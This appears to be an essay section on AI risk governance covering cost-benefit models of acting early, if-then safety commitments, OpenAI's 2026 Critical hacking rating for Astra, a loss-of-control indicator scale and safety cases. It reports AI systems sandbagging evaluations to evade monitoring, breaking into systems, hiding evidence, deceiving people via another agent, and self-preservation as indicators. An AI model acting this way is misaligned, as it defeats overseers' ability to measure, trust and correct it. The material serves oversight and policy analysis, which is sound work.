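Early action may fail because nobody yet knows which measures help, and waiting may teach people what to do. Let e be the chance that early action prevents a real catastrophe, and l the chance that later, better informed action does. If people get only one attempt, acting now costs C + p(1 − e)L on average and waiting costs pqC + p(1 − ql)L, so acting now is better when

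C/L < p(e − ql)/(1 − pq)

If p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and l = 0.8, waiting has a 40 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.8). Early action that works 60 per cent of the time is worth up to 4.4 per cent of the loss. If it works only 30 per cent of the time, waiting is better even if early action is free.

That result depends on having only one attempt. If people can try again after a failed early measure, the threshold becomes pe(1 − ql)/(1 − peq), and even the measure that works 30 per cent of the time is worth up to 3.7 per cent of the loss. So uncertainty about what works is a good reason to avoid an early measure only if that measure would be hard to undo.

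False alarms make waiting less attractive, because people who wait will sometimes incur C for a danger that isn't real. In the original model with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the threshold from 11 to 12 per cent. The larger harm is probably that people who have acted on one false alarm may ignore a real one. An early measure that turns out to be unnecessary could have the same effect.

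Action may also become politically harder, as in the economy full of weak AIs that Kokotajlo describes. If acting later costs three times as much, the threshold rises from 11 to 14 per cent. The opposition that raises the cost probably also lowers q.

People can also prepare while they wait. Suppose action costs 15 per cent of the loss, so that waiting is better at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. Raising q to 0.6 would save about 1.7 per cent of the loss on average, so preparation that achieves this is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Building the slowdown tools that AI company employees asked for in July would be this kind of preparation.

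### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 International AI Safety Report is a choice between a low e and a low q. Governments that act early on weak evidence have a low e, and those that wait for strong evidence have a low q. Research can improve both, but AI keeps changing while researchers study it.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that have already caused documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. The dilemma of whether to act now or wait for more evidence is fairly mild for documented harms such as fraud, where a government can try a rule and change it if fraud doesn't fall. It is much worse for a catastrophe, where trial and error isn't possible and there is therefore little evidence beforehand.

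Governments and companies can partly escape the dilemma by deciding now what they will do if stronger evidence appears. A reaction to the report carried by the news agency AAP highlighted such "if-then" commitments as one of the report's practical approaches, but also called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature".

### Commitments made in advance

Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

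Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks along these lines. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their shared elements include conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before protections are ready.

These commitments answer Gwern Branwen's complaint that people who promise to worry after a warning shot never say what would count as one. Once a company has named a result as a warning shot, it can't easily dismiss it as a minor bug. Commitments can also speed up the response, because much of the arguing happens beforehand.

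Conditional agreements also suit people who disagree about the danger. The median sceptic in Tetlock's study gave only a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. A sceptic who agrees to give up C if that happens has an expected loss of only 1 per cent of C, which is small for an agreement that the other side values highly.

A commitment to act on a warning sign does no good if the sign appears too late, so the sign has to be set far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to respond. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety measures before a model reaches the company's thresholds, which is sensible if the early measures are strong enough.

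Companies can usually change the commitments they make. METR lists provisions for updating the policy among the common elements of AI safety policies, and companies need them because a threshold written in 2023 may make little sense in 2026. But a company is most tempted to revise a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The best test so far is OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, which its model Astra received in 2026 under the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after an April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, remarked that it sounded "extremely high".

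OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out the rating. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

| What OpenAI had written | What happened in 2026 |
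|---|---|
| It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical | It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August |
| It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard | It paused work on Astra that failed new security requirements and continued work that met them |
| It would release such a model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It judged that they did and released Astra 27 days after the first announcement |

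OpenAI arguably complied with the wording of its commitment. It had promised to halt only until it had specified the safeguards, and it was specifying them in August. But it had not said in 2025 what a Critical standard was, so it wrote the standard after it had the model, then judged its own compliance. Because only the trigger was clear in advance, an outsider could more easily check that Astra had crossed the threshold than check whether OpenAI had done what the threshold required.

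The rating still made a difference. OpenAI announced it promptly and didn't argue that the tests had been too easy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and monitoring a model took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at release.

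It is hard to say how much of this was due to the commitment alone, because the break-in at Hugging Face was pushing OpenAI in the same direction. OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause to the break-in. It restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating.

OpenAI had also changed the commitment between 2023 and 2025, making it more cautious in some ways and less in others. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), one of the two conditions for the rating was the ability to exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects". The 2025 version is more cautious here because its condition, which covers "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to meet. Under the old wording, someone could have argued that Astra didn't meet that condition.

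In 2023 OpenAI promised to continue developing a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "high" or lower, and to release it only at "medium" or lower. Its 2025 promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk leaves more to judgement. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk of severe harm, though Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion is the easiest path to the point of no return. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning for this change "entirely unpersuasive".

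In an example scenario in the 2023 document, staff forecast a Critical hacking rating six months ahead, and OpenAI stops training until it has safeguards in place. With Astra, the public warning came after the model existed, while OpenAI was still adding encryption and other protections for its weights. Anyone who stole the weights before then would have had a model that OpenAI thought might be Critical.

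Commitments like these depend heavily on the company that makes them:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.
- The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.
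- Companies can also reach different conclusions about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.
- In May, OpenAI (2026) noted that its framework includes practices that go beyond current law, so outsiders have little power to enforce them.

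A model might also hide the ability that a threshold is meant to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, a future model that underperformed on its own initiative could keep scoring below a threshold long after its actual ability had passed it.

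### Signs of losing control

OpenAI's threshold measures what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes watching how models behave. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the behaviour they would expect to see before people lose control of an AI system, then record each documented case. The proposal has seven indicators:

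- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its instructions.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, data or human help beyond what people have allowed.
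- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues a goal that worked in training but does harm in new situations.
- **Drift:** it gradually becomes less aligned over repeated rounds of deployment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that all seven indicators had already appeared by February 2026, so an indicator's presence alone can't be the trigger. Their warning levels depend on how often and where the behaviour occurs.

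| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

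In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Verma says that people can still correct course at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. A response that takes years therefore has to begin well before Level 4, perhaps at Level 1 or 2.

The events of 2026 show how hard it can be to assign a level. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests Level 1, but the computers they broke into were real. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, an agent hid evidence, used a second agent to deceive people and broke into someone's email. This case had at least three indicators and clear concealment, both signs of Level 4, but such behavior wasn't widespread. Two analysts could reasonably rate these events three levels apart, and a government that had tied its response to the levels would then face the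 dispute that advance commitments are supposed to prevent.

Stating which signs are necessary and which are sufficient for each level could fix the problem. Governments would also have to attach a response to each level, because the February proposal mainly describes what to watch for and leaves specific remedies to later publications.

### Making developers show that it is safe

Under all these schemes, development continues until somebody finds a sign of danger. If the sign is late or hidden, development continues for too long. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, suggests instead requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of detailed argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries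 use.

A lack of evidence would then stop development instead of permitting it. People would bear some of C early, even if the danger turned out not to be real. The protection would be only as good as the standard of proof, and OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A weak standard could add paperwork but let developers continue much as before.

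Rivals would also have to accept the same standard, or the careful companies would fall behind. OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit, but has not said where the limits should be. Branwen's objection to perplexity applies here too, since the score at which a model becomes dangerous may be no easier to identify than the score at which it becomes useful.
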